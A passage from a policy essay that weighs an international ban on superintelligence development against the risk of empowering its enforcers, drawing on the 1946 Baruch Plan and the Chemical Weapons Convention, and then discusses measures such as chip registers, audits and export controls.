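The main objection to a ban or any strict limit on pace is that anyone strong enough to enforce it worldwide could become a dangerous new controller.

Governments faced this problem in 1946. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. The American officials and scientists whose ideas he adapted thought inspectors alone would fail, because the same plants can make fuel for electricity and material for bombs. Under his plan, states that broke the rules could not use a Security Council veto to escape punishment, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

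The Soviet Union wanted countries to destroy existing bombs first. It also objected that the United States and its friends would have a majority in the authority, which could interfere throughout the Soviet economy. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained in the vote that December, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb less than three years later. It was already working on that bomb during the negotiations, so it might have refused a fairer plan too. But its complaint was reasonable, because from Moscow the proposal looked like an American monopoly followed by an international one that Americans would lead.

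Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty they propose "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the risk is lower than on the present course. Advocates of a treaty can also reply that racing could give one group overwhelming power. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes Kokotajlo, who wrote that companies which did manage to control superintelligence would create "the most intense concentration of power in human history". Anyone who opposes a ban because it would empower its enforcers has to compare that risk with the concentration of power that racing could produce.

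A body that stops people from building a weapon doesn't need to have one. By 2023, international inspectors had overseen the destruction of every chemical weapon that members of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, without becoming a world power. Baruch's authority would have held the dangerous material, but under MIRI's draft nobody would have a superintelligence. The United States and China would each check compliance independently, so neither would have to trust the other's inspectors.

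These replies answer the fear of a world dictator better than the fear that two countries would dominate the rest. The council that ran the agreement would at first consist only of the United States and China, and a small country that wanted to train its own large model would have to obey them or face sanctions. The monitored facilities would also hold most of the world's AI chips, which would be very useful to a government that decided to abandon the agreement. The ban on research would require officials to spend decades monitoring what scientists study, in countries with very different ideas about free speech. Adding other countries to the council and setting an expiry date that members must vote to extend would reduce these dangers, though each would make the agreement slower or less certain.

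### Measures that suit every answer

Some measures make sense on any of these views. Someone who thinks only the holder matters should want good security, because theft would change who holds the technology. Someone who trusts careful developers needs audits to identify them. An advocate of a ban needs to know where the chips are. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the idea of a special danger, agreed in their joint essay that transparency, auditing and incident reporting are useful.

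The other policies often conflict with each other. Export controls may preserve democracies' lead in AI, but they make China less willing to agree to a common pace. Publishing models spreads power more widely and helps defenders, but it makes a later ban almost impossible to enforce. A licence strict enough to keep out careless companies may leave two or three companies with too much power. To choose between these policies, even a government that favours regulation has to decide what it thinks the risk depends on.

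A government can, however, prefer measures that it could later undo or build on. It can lift a limit on training if its fears turn out to be mistaken, but nobody can take back a model once its parameters are public. A register of AI chips would help it enforce export controls this year and verify a treaty in ten years, if it wanted one by then.
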